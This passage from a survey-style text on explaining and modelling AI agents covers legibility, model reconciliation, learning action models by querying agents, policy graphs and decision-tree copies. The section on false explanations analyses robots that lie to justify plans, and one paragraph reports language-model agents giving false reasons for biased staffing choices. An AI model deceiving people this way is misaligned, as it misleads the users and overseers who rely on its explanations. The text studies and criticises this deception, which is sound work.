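
Suppose the courier also has a charger halfway up the ramp, which it can't reach by the lift. A colleague who doesn't know d1 sees the courier turn up the ramp with a liquid parcel. *R* is 1 for the charger and 4/7 for the delivery, because in the colleague's model the lift would have been the better route for the delivery. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and *τ* is 0.2, the colleague should be about 90% sure that the courier is heading for the charger. Someone who knows that the lift is closed to this parcel would give each goal 50%.

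Persiani and Hellström therefore insist that the planner has to measure legibility in the observer's model of the robot rather than the robot's own. But they leave aside cases like the courier's, where the two models differ so much that the observer needs corrections first. The courier has only one route for a liquid, so it can't reveal its goal by choosing another and would have to say where it is going.

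*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) treats behaviour and explanation as two ways to bring the observer's model closer to the agent's. Both models have the same structure but can assign different probabilities. The agent picks the explanation that would most raise the probability the observer assigns to the agent's real plan and beliefs.

The paper summarises experiments from 2022. In one, people tried to guess a robot's goal as it announced the steps of its plan. They identified the goal much faster when the robot announced the most informative steps first than when it announced the steps in order or in reverse. The most informative steps were usually those that directly achieved the goal, so the courier should announce "hand over the parcel" before "take the ramp".

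Another experiment made a trained agent's movements more legible as it crossed tunnels with patches of different colours, one of which was its target. At the strongest setting, its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. The observer was a mathematical model, so the gain may not carry over to people.

Using a copy of the agent as the observer makes the two models easy to compare. Persiani and Hellström argue that this choice doesn't limit the method, since one can always build a larger model that contains both the agent's concepts and the person's. That is true in principle, but someone still has to find out what the person's concepts are. None of these methods removes the need to learn what a person believes, a problem much like learning a model of an agent from the outside.

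### Explanations that are false

Model reconciliation normally allows only corrections that match the robot's own model. These corrections can still be false, because that model may be wrong, but the robot can't make them up. If a designer removes this restriction, the same search can find explanations that satisfy the person but contradict the robot's model.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, give the example of a robot whose commander asks it to photograph a swimming pool. The robot takes a long detour, although the commander's map shows direct routes. The shortest true explanation makes two corrections to the map, both to add rubble. The robot could also explain the detour with a single false correction, that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. They call this a lie of omission, because the robot denies something that is in its own model. A lie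 of commission adds something that isn't in the model, such as rubble in front of that door.

The courier's case is similar. Suppose it falsely tells its user that the lift is out of order. The ramp becomes optimal in her model and stays optimal if she later learns d1, d2 and d3 in any order. The true explanation needs two facts to last as well, so a system that rewards short, lasting explanations would choose the lie. She would then wrongly expect the next dry parcel to go by the ramp.

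If the corrections can be false, they can justify a bad plan. A badly programmed courier that always takes the ramp could justify every trip by claiming that the lift is broken. Completeness, conciseness and monotonicity all describe the person's model after the explanation, but none requires that model to be true. In a study that asks people only whether they accept a plan, a false explanation could therefore score as highly as a true one.

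A robot can also mislead through its behaviour. In another of the pool scenes, the robot climbs over rubble, taking exactly the route the commander expects, because its real goal is to relax by the water. The plan is explicable, so the commander has no reason to ask about it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue from definitions and invented scenarios, and they did not test whether people would believe such lies. They stress that somebody has to program this kind of deception deliberately. Searching for lies is also harder than searching for truths, because there are far more false models than true corrections. The exception is leaving things out, which every minimal explanation does.

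Some people might defend a lie that is quicker to tell than the truth or helps a team work better. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such lies with those in medicine, where doctors once deceived patients for their own good and now do so less, partly because it damaged trust. They conclude that designers should avoid such deception or get people's consent to it in advance. The courier's user can't tell from the explanation alone whether the lift is broken, but she could give the robot a dry parcel and see which way it goes.

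## Learning a symbolic model by questioning the agent

A user runs a small experiment when she gives the courier robot a dry parcel to check what she has heard about the lift. Software can run hundreds of such experiments on an agent and turn the results into a table of actions like the courier's, without anyone reading the agent's program. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) shows how to choose the experiments so that a manageable number is enough.

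The method needs the names of the agent's actions, a simulator where the agent can carry them out, and a vocabulary. The user supplies the vocabulary, a list of facts she understands, such as "parcel on robot", each with a definition that a program can check against the simulator. The agent doesn't need to know these terms.

A question consists of a starting state and a list of actions. The software sets the simulator to that state and has the agent try the actions in order. The answer is the number of actions the agent completed and the state it ended in. For instance, a delivery agent told to load the same package into a truck twice would complete one action and end with the package in the truck.

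Verma and colleagues note that some agents could predict outcomes themselves instead of using an outside simulator. The software would then learn a model of what the agent predicts, which might differ from what actually happens.

### How many models there could be

For each action and each fact, the action may require the fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may also make the fact true, make it false, or leave it alone. That gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, since an action that requires a fact to be true has no need to make it true, and likewise for false. With seven combinations left, the number of possible models is

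7^(actions × facts)

Two actions and five facts give 7^10 possible models, or about 280 million. The courier has five actions, and its table uses seven facts: robot at dock, robot at office, parcel at dock, parcel on robot, parcel delivered, parcel lift-safe, and sealing kit present. That gives 7^35 possible models, or about 4 × 10^29, which is far too many to test one by one.

The method avoids this by using abstract models, which leave some entries blank. An entry records how one fact appears in the preconditions, or in the effects, of one action, so the courier has 5 × 7 × 2 = 70 entries. The software starts with all of them blank and fills them in one at a time. Each entry has three candidates, because the fact can appear as true, appear as false, or not appear.

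If the agent's behaviour contradicts a candidate, the software rejects that candidate and every more detailed model that contains the same entry. Rejecting one abstract model removes three models with one more entry filled in, nine with two more, and so on. For the courier, rejecting the candidate in which take-lift doesn't depend on lift-safety removes about 1.6 × 10^29 complete models, three-sevenths of the total.

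### Choosing a question that separates two candidates

A question is useful only if two candidate models predict different answers to it. To find one, the software gives an ordinary planner a planning problem that contains two copies of the state, one for each candidate. Every action changes both copies. The goal is to reach a point where the copies differ, or where one candidate allows the next action and the other does not. The plan that reaches this goal becomes the question. Verma and colleagues prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when some question of this form can separate the two candidates.

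Suppose the software is testing whether hand-over makes "parcel delivered" true, and the robot and the parcel start at the dock. Hand-over would fail if requested first, whichever candidate is right. If the software has already learned enough about the other actions, the planner can find the sequence load, take-ramp, hand-over, for which the candidates' predictions differ only at the last step.

To find out whether the lift requires a lift-safe parcel, the software can start the courier at the dock with a parcel on board and tell it to take the lift. The table applies when nothing else prevents the trip.

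| | Dry parcel | Unsealed liquid parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: parcel must be lift-safe | reaches office | stays at dock |
| Candidate: parcel must not be lift-safe | stays at dock | reaches office |
| Candidate: makes no difference | reaches office | reaches office |
| What the courier does | reaches office | stays at dock |

The trip with the dry parcel rules out the candidate model in which the parcel must not be lift-safe. The failure with the liquid parcel then rules out every model in which taking the lift does not require the parcel to be lift-safe.

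Without the successful trip, we would learn much less from the failure. The robot might have stayed at the dock because there was no sealing kit, or because the lift doesn't allow a robot carrying something. Take-lift alone has 7^7 = 823,543 possible descriptions, and the failure by itself rules out only 78,125 of them. The successful dry trip leaves 972, and the failure of an otherwise identical liquid trip reduces these to 324.

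The algorithm therefore keeps both candidates when the agent can't finish the actions in a question. It searches stored states for one in which the agent can do the failed action, then changes one fact at a time to see which ones the action depends on.

### Results on ten planning problems

Verma and colleagues tested the method on ten problems from the International Planning Competition. They hid the problems' models from the software, and it learned the correct ones. These five problems show how the number of questions grew.

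| Problem | Facts | Actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

The average time per question was under 25 milliseconds for every problem except Freecell, where it was 2.24 seconds. The courier's model has about as many entries to fill in as Blocksworld's, which has 72, so completing it might take around 50 questions.

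They also tried two simulated environments, Sokoban and Doors, that show their states as pictures, and wrote image classifiers to detect each fact. The software again learned the correct models, asking an average of 201 questions for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. Doors has only ten facts and two actions, which makes 40 entries, so the number of entries can be a poor predictor of the number of questions.

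These conditions were favourable because every agent's true model was a table of exactly the kind the method searches for, and the vocabulary fitted it. The results show that the search is efficient, but not that such a table can describe the behaviour of, say, a neural network.

Even a correct table leaves out the agent's costs and goals, because the method learns only preconditions and effects. A user with the learned model of the courier would know that a dry parcel can go by the lift or by the ramp, but not that the robot prefers the lift. She would need more information to predict what the robot will do.

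### Finding causes by intervening

Each question is an intervention, because the software sets the state itself instead of waiting for it to occur. If two starting states differ in a single fact and the agent succeeds from only one of them, that fact caused the difference in outcome. Verma and colleagues therefore call the learned model a causal model, and say people can use it to investigate what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if the courier had had a sealing kit.

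An observer sees such a pair of states only by chance. When the courier took the ramp at night with a parcel that was both liquid and heavy, that observation left seven of the eight possible explanations open. Three questions would identify the correct one, if they asked about a light liquid parcel by day, a heavy dry parcel by day, and a light dry parcel at night. Each answer would halve the number of possible models, from eight to four to two to one.

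Language models also learn better when they choose their own experiments. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng (2025) had them work out the rules of black-box programs, formal languages and mathematical equations, and they did better when they could choose the inputs than when they only observed. Geng also gave one language model the data another had collected, and found that part of the improvement came from devising the questions. Studies of human learning have found something similar. If that applies here, a user who reads a finished table may understand the agent less well than one who helped to question it.

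### From keystrokes to capabilities

The courier's actions have names a user can understand, but a game-playing agent just presses keys, and a courier with a learned policy might only send commands to its wheels. A table of preconditions and effects for each key would be correct but of little use to most people.

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) presents a method that automatically finds larger units of behaviour, called capabilities, which are things the agent can bring about through its own planning or policy. Its example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player, Link, has to get a key, defeat the monster Ganon and escape through a door. The agent receives pixels and presses one of five keys, while the user would like to know about capabilities such as "pick key" or "defeat Ganon".

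The method has five steps:

1. The software gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a target state, and records the states it passes through.
2. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats, because many keystrokes change nothing that the vocabulary can describe.
3. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability. If Ganon is alive beside Link in one state and gone in the next, the candidate's effects include Ganon's defeat.
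4. The software replaces particular objects and places with variables and merges candidates that then match. Defeating a monster in one square and defeating it in another become the same capability.
5. It completes the preconditions and effects by asking questions chosen in the same way as before.

The agent has no "defeat Ganon" command, so the software converts each question into waypoints, which are states for the agent to reach one after another by its own means. To find out whether defeating Ganon requires him to be alive or already dead, the software starts with a live Ganon beside Link and asks the agent to reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which rules out the candidate model that requires Ganon to be dead already.

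Capabilities describe what an agent can achieve but may leave out how. Suppose a courier robot with a learned policy takes dry parcels to the office by the lift and unsealed liquids by the ramp. If the vocabulary contains only the dock and the office, the capability "bring the parcel to the office" has no precondition that the parcel be safe for the lift, since the robot delivers both kinds. The model can include the lift rule only if the user adds a fact such as "robot in lift", which divides the trip into smaller capabilities.

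Verma and colleagues tested the method on four games, using agents that searched for a route and agents that followed a hand-coded policy. The policy agents needed more questions in almost every case, because the waypoints often didn't fit their policies and the agents failed to reach them. If an agent searches every route and fails, the target is unreachable, but a policy agent may fail only because its policy doesn't lead there. The model learned from a policy agent therefore describes what the agent would do, which can be less than its controls allow.

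### Do people find capabilities easier to use?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and assigned them at random to two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the agent's keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Both groups matched each description to a short summary.

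Each person then answered five questions. A question showed two pictures of the game and asked which of five sequences would take the agent from the first to the second. The sequences consisted of keystrokes for one group and capabilities for the other. After checks on the quality of the responses, the results cover 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper says that the researchers discarded 23 responses, but these numbers imply 24.)

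The capability group answered faster on all five questions (p<0.05 for each) and gave more correct answers. The paper reports significance tests for the times but not for accuracy.

The study supports the modest claim that people find it easier to reason about an agent in terms of capabilities than keystrokes. Part of the difference in time may come from the answer options, because crossing a game board usually takes more keystrokes than capabilities, and longer sequences take longer to check. Keystrokes are also a weak comparison. Testing another group with capability descriptions written by someone who knew the game would have shown whether the learned descriptions were as good.

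The questions also tested whether people could work out which sequence would produce a given result, which is what someone giving the agent instructions needs to know. They did not test whether people could predict which of several possible things the agent would choose to do.

### When the same action can end differently

The methods described so far assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, but real robots can drop things and lifts can get stuck. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the questioning to actions with several possible outcomes, using a method called QACE. In the paper's example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and changes nothing in the remaining 10%.

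A fixed list of actions doesn't work well for such a robot, because the right next step depends on what has just happened. QACE therefore gives the agent a small policy to follow, such as "if there is an item on the table and your arm is empty, pick it up; if you are holding an item, go to the dishwasher". The agent runs each policy several times (five in the experiments). The software first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates how likely each one is by counting how often it occurred.

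The researchers tried QACE on five simulated agents, including the café robot, a warehouse robot and an elevator controller. The models it learned were almost identical to the true ones. Four of the agents were also compatible with GLIB, an earlier method that learns by setting the agent distant goals. On those four, QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB used to reach its best accuracy. QACE also finished sooner on all of them except the warehouse robot, which had only two capabilities.

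Rare outcomes take more runs to learn. If the courier's lift got stuck one time in ten, five trips would all succeed 59% of the time. Combining the counts from many questions helps QACE, but the proof that its probabilities are correct holds only as the number of runs grows without limit.

QACE still requires the names of the agent's capabilities as input. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, by Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023), addresses how to discover capabilities when outcomes are uncertain. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) studied black-box systems such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which people increasingly use to make sequences of decisions. Their method creates test tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible sequences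 of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. It then uses the results of these tasks to narrow down the possible models of the system's capabilities.

### When the agent changes

A learned model goes out of date when the agent changes. Relearning it from scratch is safe but slow. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) take the old model and a short record of the agent's current behaviour, work out which entries in the model may have changed, and question the agent only about those.

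New abilities are easier to spot than lost ones. If the record shows the courier riding in the lift with an open bucket, the old lift-safe precondition must be wrong. But a record of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do, so Nayyar and colleagues look for indirect evidence. They put the agent in a mode where it always takes the shortest plan, and compare its plans with those the old model would produce. If the old model gives a shorter plan, the agent has probably lost an ability.

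Their comparison counts steps, so it would miss some changes in the courier. Suppose the lift stops accepting heavy parcels, and the courier starts taking them by the ramp. The old and new plans both have three steps, although the new one has a higher cost. Comparing costs would reveal the change, but someone would have to give the software those costs.

Nayyar and colleagues tested the method on six planning problems, with a record of ten actions for each. When half the entries had changed, the method needed 61 questions for Rovers, while the original method needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. For Gripper, it needed 6.5 questions on average, compared with 15 for the original.

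The faster method is less accurate than the original, which asks about every entry and ends with a fully correct model. It can miss any change that left no sign in the record. With more than half the entries changed, it was still at least 70% accurate on five of the six problems, but a user can't tell which entries are wrong. It seems best suited to small updates, and Nayyar and colleagues leave open how large a change has to be before starting again makes more sense.

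### Simulated and real behaviour

A model learned in a simulator is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulated ramp is always clear but the real one is often blocked, the software will learn that the ramp always works. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that programming errors in the simulator would affect the results. The agent also has to behave in the simulator as it does elsewhere.

Questioning an agent without a simulator can be dangerous. The obvious way to test the lift rule is to load the courier with an open bucket of paint and tell it to take the lift, which is harmless only in simulation. But users may not have access to a simulator, and the QACE researchers leave for future work the problem of determining when it is safe to ask the real agent such questions.

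The software also needs access to every relevant fact. In the simulator, it can look up whether a parcel is liquid. A real courier robot has to find out from a sensor or a label, and it might mistake a carton of juice for a box of books. It would then take the juice up in the lift, even though the learned model correctly contains the rule that liquids can't go in it.

### The limits of the user's vocabulary

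The proof that the 2021 method finds the right model assumes that the user's terms can express it. Suppose the user supplies the positions of the courier robot and the parcel but no fact about what the parcel contains. The robot may then lift the parcel in some states and fail in others that are identical in the user's terms, and no deterministic model in those terms can fit both results. A method that allows for chance might report that the lift works some of the time, even though a fixed rule determines when it works.

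Missing terms can also lead the software to infer the wrong cause. If every liquid parcel in the simulator happens to be heavy, and the vocabulary includes "heavy" but not "liquid", the software may conclude that the lift is closed to heavy parcels rather than liquid ones, because its questions cannot separate causes that the vocabulary does not distinguish.

The definitions of terms can also be faulty. One example in the capabilities paper defines block *a* as "on" block *b* if it is higher and in the same vertical line. By this definition, the top block of a stack of three is on the bottom one, even though they don't touch. Verma and colleagues say that vocabularies can be inaccurate in this way. They point to separate research on finding out which concepts a user has or teaching her new ones.

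A vocabulary can even contain all the relevant facts and still fail. The 2021 method describes an action's preconditions as a list of facts that must all hold, so it can't express a choice between them. Suppose the user supplies "liquid" and "sealed", and the courier's rule is that the parcel must be either not liquid or sealed. Starting from a successful trip with a dry, unsealed parcel, the software would wrongly infer that the parcel must not be liquid. Starting from a trip with a sealed liquid, it would wrongly infer that the parcel must be sealed. Adding "lift-safe" to the vocabulary would solve the problem, but only someone who already suspected the rule would be likely to think of it.

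## Learning a model of the agent from records of its behaviour

Outsiders who can't question an agent may still be able to watch it and log its behaviour. For example, a building manager who isn't allowed to experiment with a courier robot can record what it carries and which way it goes, and a program can use those records to learn a model of the robot's policy.

### Counting actions in a policy graph

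Hayes and Shah set out the basic method in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). Researchers now call the resulting model a policy graph. To build one:

1. Someone chooses a set of readable facts, called predicates, such as "the parcel is liquid".
2. A program works out which predicates hold in each recorded situation. Situations with the same predicates count as the same state.
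3. The program counts how often each action followed each state, and which state came next.

The counts give two estimates:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = (times the agent did *a* in *s*) / (times it was in *s*)

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = (times *s′* came next) / (times the agent did *a* in *s*)

The first estimate describes the agent's policy, and the second describes how the world responds. A drawing of the graph shows states as points and actions as arrows between them.

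In an invented example, the manager has a log of 40 journeys by a courier whose policy is a neural network, and uses a single predicate, whether the parcel is liquid.

| Parcel | Journeys | By lift | By ramp | Estimated chance of lift | Estimated chance of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 100% |
| Dry | 28 | 26 | 2 | 93% | 7% |

The program answers "what will you do if the parcel is liquid?" by looking up the row for liquid parcels, and replies that the robot will take the ramp. It answers "when do you take the ramp?" by finding the states in which the robot usually takes it and looking for a short description of them. In this case the description is "when the parcel is liquid", which covers 12 of the 14 ramp journeys.

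The estimate of 100% is less certain than it looks. If the robot really took the lift with a proportion *p* of liquid parcels, the chance of seeing 12 ramp journeys in a row would be (1 − *p*)^12. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

At 95% confidence, the true lift rate for liquids could be as high as about 22%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the manager would need to see 59 liquid parcels go by the ramp and none by the lift, which would take about 200 journeys at the current mix of parcels. The calculation assumes that the journeys are independent. If all 12 liquids were tins of paint that arrived on one morning when the lift was crowded, they would be much weaker evidence.

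The manager can't tell from the log why the two dry parcels went by the ramp. The manager could add predicates for heavy parcels, night-time and a low battery, but four yes-or-no predicates make 16 possible states, which leaves only two or three journeys for each. Even if all three journeys in a state were by the ramp, the true lift rate there could be as high as 63%. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) discusses this trade-off between a rich description and enough observations of each state, and recommends keeping the original recordings so that people can change the predicates later.

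They also measure, in bits, how much uncertainty a description leaves about what the agent does next. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If the manager ignores what is in the parcel, the log leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the route. Knowing whether the parcel is liquid reduces this to 0.26 bits. A low figure doesn't by itself show that a description is good, because a description so detailed that every journey was unique would leave no uncertainty but would be useless for predicting the next journey.

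### Adding goals to the graph

A basic policy graph explains an action only by the state in which the agent took it, but people usually want to know what the action was for. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, therefore let the user add guesses about the agent's goals, called desires. Unlike a BDI agent's desires, these are hypotheses that the log may not support. Each desire *d* consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the courier, "deliver" could mean handing over the parcel at the office, and "charge" could mean plugging in at the charger halfway up the ramp.

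The program then computes an intention value *I_d*(*s*) for each state, which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil *d* from there. In a state where the agent can't fulfil the desire immediately, this is an average over what might happen next:

*I_d*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *I_d*(*s′*)

The sum runs over every action *a* and next state *s′* in the log. The program starts from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire and works backwards. It ignores contributions below a tiny cut-off so that it doesn't follow loops forever.

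Suppose the courier delivered all 40 parcels and stopped to charge on both dry ramp journeys and 3 of the 12 liquid ones.

| State | Intention value for "deliver" | Intention value for "charge" |
|---|---|---|
| At dock, dry parcel | 100% | 7% |
| At dock, liquid parcel | 100% | 25% |
| In lift, dry parcel | 100% | 0% |
| On ramp below charger, dry parcel | 100% | 100% |
| On ramp below charger, liquid parcel | 100% | 25% |

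A robot with a 7% chance of charging hardly "intends" to charge. The user therefore sets a commitment threshold, and the program attributes an intention to the agent only in states where the value reaches that threshold. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the effect of the threshold in two ways. Interpretability is the share of the time that the agent is in a state with an attributed intention. Reliability is the average intention value in those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. These are the figures for "charge", counting the courier once at the dock and once on its way:

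| Threshold | States with the intention to charge | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | on ramp with dry parcel | 2.5% | 100% |
| 20% | the above, and both states with a liquid parcel | 32.5% | 31% |
| 5% | the above, and at dock with dry parcel | 67.5% | 19% |

Lowering the threshold gives more of the robot's behaviour a purpose, but the robot fulfils that purpose less often.

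The reliability figure comes from the graph's own estimates, not from new journeys. It also relies on the assumption that the agent's next action depends only on its current state as the predicates describe it. This assumption would be wrong if the courier charges whenever its battery is low. The true chance of charging with a dry parcel would then be close to 100% on some journeys and close to zero on others, rather than the 7% shown in the table.

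The program can use these values to answer three more questions. For "what do you intend to do?", it lists the intentions that reach the threshold. For "how will you do it?", it repeatedly moves to whichever next state has the highest intention value until the agent can fulfil the desire. Because this shows only the best case, a second version follows randomly chosen paths, including those that fail. For "why did you do that?", the program checks whether the action increased the value of an intention the agent already had.

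The last of these can miss a good answer. When the courier robot turns up the ramp with a dry parcel, the value for "charge" jumps from 7% to 100%, so charging at the dock seems an ideal explanation. The program doesn't consider it, because with a threshold of 50% the robot did not yet have that intention before the turn. "Deliver" is above the threshold, but turning up the ramp doesn't increase it. A fallback test accepts any action after which the value is at least as high as before, so the program can reply that the robot took the ramp in order to deliver the parcel. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot chose the ramp, since it could also have delivered the parcel by the lift.

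### What the graphs showed in a cooking game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents make onion soup. An agent has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and take it to a serving point. Most of the agents had learned through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy according to the rewards it receives. The researchers stopped the training early, so the agents still behaved erratically at times.

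The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. The predicates covered what each agent was holding, the state of the pots, the direction of the nearest items and where the partner was. They tested three desires: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding one to a pot that already had some, and serving soup.

The graph showed that two agents trained together in a cramped kitchen had divided the work completely, with one cooking and the other serving. The game rewards only serving, so the reward alone would not have shown the cook's role. When the researchers replaced one agent with another that moved at random, the random agent's intention scores were extremely low. This is a useful check, because the method would be worthless if it found as much purpose in random behaviour.

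The researchers also explained single decisions. In one state, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player stood in front of a pot of finished soup, holding a dish. Its intention value for serving was 0.505, just over the threshold of 0.5. Picking up the soup raised the value by 0.08 on average, and the best path from there was to move right, move down and serve. By examining the graph further, they found that the original value was so low because the partner was close to the dishes and often picked one up, and the agent then tended to leave the serving to the partner. With a threshold of 0.51, the method would have attributed no intention to the agent in this state.

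The results for the second kitchen depended heavily on the user's guesses about what the agents desired. A counter divided this kitchen, so one agent had to pass onions and dishes to the other, which could cook and serve. The researchers found no intentions in the agents that did the passing and left them out of the results. Passing items was essential to making soup, but it received no intention value because nobody had included it in the list of desires.

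Low interpretability can also result from an agent's circumstances. One cooking agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions because its partner kept blocking it. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that this agent behaved irrationally.

Nobody has yet tested whether these answers help people. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not include human studies, and they accept that such studies may be needed to fit the explanations to what people want.

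### Does the agent really "intend" anything?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think it is justified to say that a neural network "intends" to serve soup if such language proves useful, reliable and easy to understand. The claim seems to go beyond what a record of behaviour can show, and they concede that some agents may have no explicit intentions and that attributing intentions to them can be dangerous. But people do this anyway, often after watching only a few examples, and the researchers would rather turn these guesses into numbers that people can test. Their position resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

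I find this convincing as a defence of the predictions, but people infer more than a prediction from the word "intends". Somebody who intends to deliver a parcel will look for another route or ask for help if the ramp is closed. The courier's log has no journeys with a closed ramp, so an intention value of 100% for "deliver" is no evidence that the robot would do either.

A high value may also reflect the surroundings more than the agent. A trolley on rails that lead to the office would score 100% for "deliver". *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) makes this criticism of the intention value, which combines how strongly the agent is drawn to a goal with how easy the goal is to reach. Montese proposes comparing it with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with that goal in mind. With a dry parcel at the dock, the courier could raise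 its chance of charging to 100% by taking the ramp and plugging in. Its actual value is 7%, so charging is easy but the courier seldom does it. The comparison is less helpful for "deliver", where both values are 100%.

Montese and her colleagues have applied intention-aware graphs to recordings of self-driving cars, with desires such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. She says that no existing method can explain how an agent weighs several intentions at once, and she is working on one. In her example, a car that is about to change lanes brakes when another vehicle cuts in. A good explanation would be that the car wanted both to change lanes and to stay safe, and gave priority to safety.

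Some researchers avoid the word "intend" even when the behaviour looks deliberate. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which agents built on language models assigned employees to projects. Some of the agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a certain colleague. Among agents using openly available models, 135 acted on this preference, and 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons for doing so. Taraz and colleagues call this deception, which they define as systematically trying to make another agent believe something false, but they leave intent out of their labels, partly because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

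An explanation can avoid most of the problem by including the evidence. "In this situation it has gone on to serve soup about half the time" gives the listener the same prediction as "it intends to serve soup", but is less likely to suggest abilities that nobody has observed.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A policy graph with thousands of states is hard to read, even if each state has a clear description. A decision tree is a more compact model, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which every path ends in an action. A program can build one from a log by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the agent's actions. One test is enough for the courier's log, because the courier takes the ramp if the parcel is liquid and the lift otherwise.

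This tree agrees with the robot on 38 of the 40 journeys, or 95%. Researchers often use this percentage to measure the fidelity of a copied policy, but it can hide a serious error. Suppose that only one parcel in a hundred were liquid. A tree that always predicted the lift would agree with the robot about 92% of the time, and the tree that tests for liquids would agree about 93% of the time. But the tree that always predicted the lift would be wrong about every liquid parcel, where the user most needs a warning.

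In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used simple models to copy neural networks that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man, RoadRunner and LunarLander. They recorded each network's actions as it played, then trained a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression on the records. The logistic regression scores each action by adding up weighted inputs and picks the action with the highest score. They also used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs, to show which inputs mattered most to the original network.

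The researchers tested the copies by having them play the games. The table gives each copy's score as a percentage of the original network's score. PPO, DQN and A2C are reinforcement learning methods.

| Game and training method | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
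| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

Linear regression did badly in almost every case. It produces a single number, which the researchers rounded to get an action's number, and this makes little sense when neighbouring numbers stand for unrelated actions. The table leaves out the A2C networks for the other two games because those networks always took the same action, which any copy could match perfectly.

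The last row shows that a copy can score well without being faithful. The logistic regression earned almost twice as many points as the network it was copying, although it chose the same action in only 73.0% of states. The tree agreed with the network more often, in 78.0% of states, but earned less than half the points. A few wrong actions at critical moments can make a lander crash, and they may also lead the copy into situations that the network never encountered. Qian and colleagues treat the score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. For explanation, fidelity should come first, because a copy that plays much better than the agent will mislead people about the agent's mistakes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a similar warning about policy graphs that outperform the agents they describe.

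Qian and colleagues tested the full trees to get these scores, but printed only the first three levels to keep them legible. The short tree for Ms. Pac-Man may not play as well as the network, or agree with it as often as the full tree does.

Even a short tree is useful only if people can understand its tests. The LunarLander trees test physical quantities such as the craft's vertical speed. In one example, the craft is falling quickly and hardly rotating, and the tree's output is to fire the main engine. The trees for the other two games test 16 numerical features that a neural network extracts from the screen. A typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope to replace these features with meaningful ones.

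They also ran a study in which 50 people received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and the values of some features. Participants answered four questions about which action the tree would output, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves comprehension and trust.

The study supports little of that conclusion. It tested whether people could follow a flowchart, which they might do perfectly without understanding anything about the agent. It had no group without the tree, and no one had to predict the original network's actions. The materials also seem inconsistent, because the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13. Nobody could have used that tree to answer those questions, so participants may have seen a different one.

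### Putting a learned tree into words

Qian and colleagues also had a language model turn the trees into English. They prompted it to follow the path through the tree for a given state, report the action at the end, and explain in two or three sentences why the agent chose it. In the published example, the model follows the path correctly and explains that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

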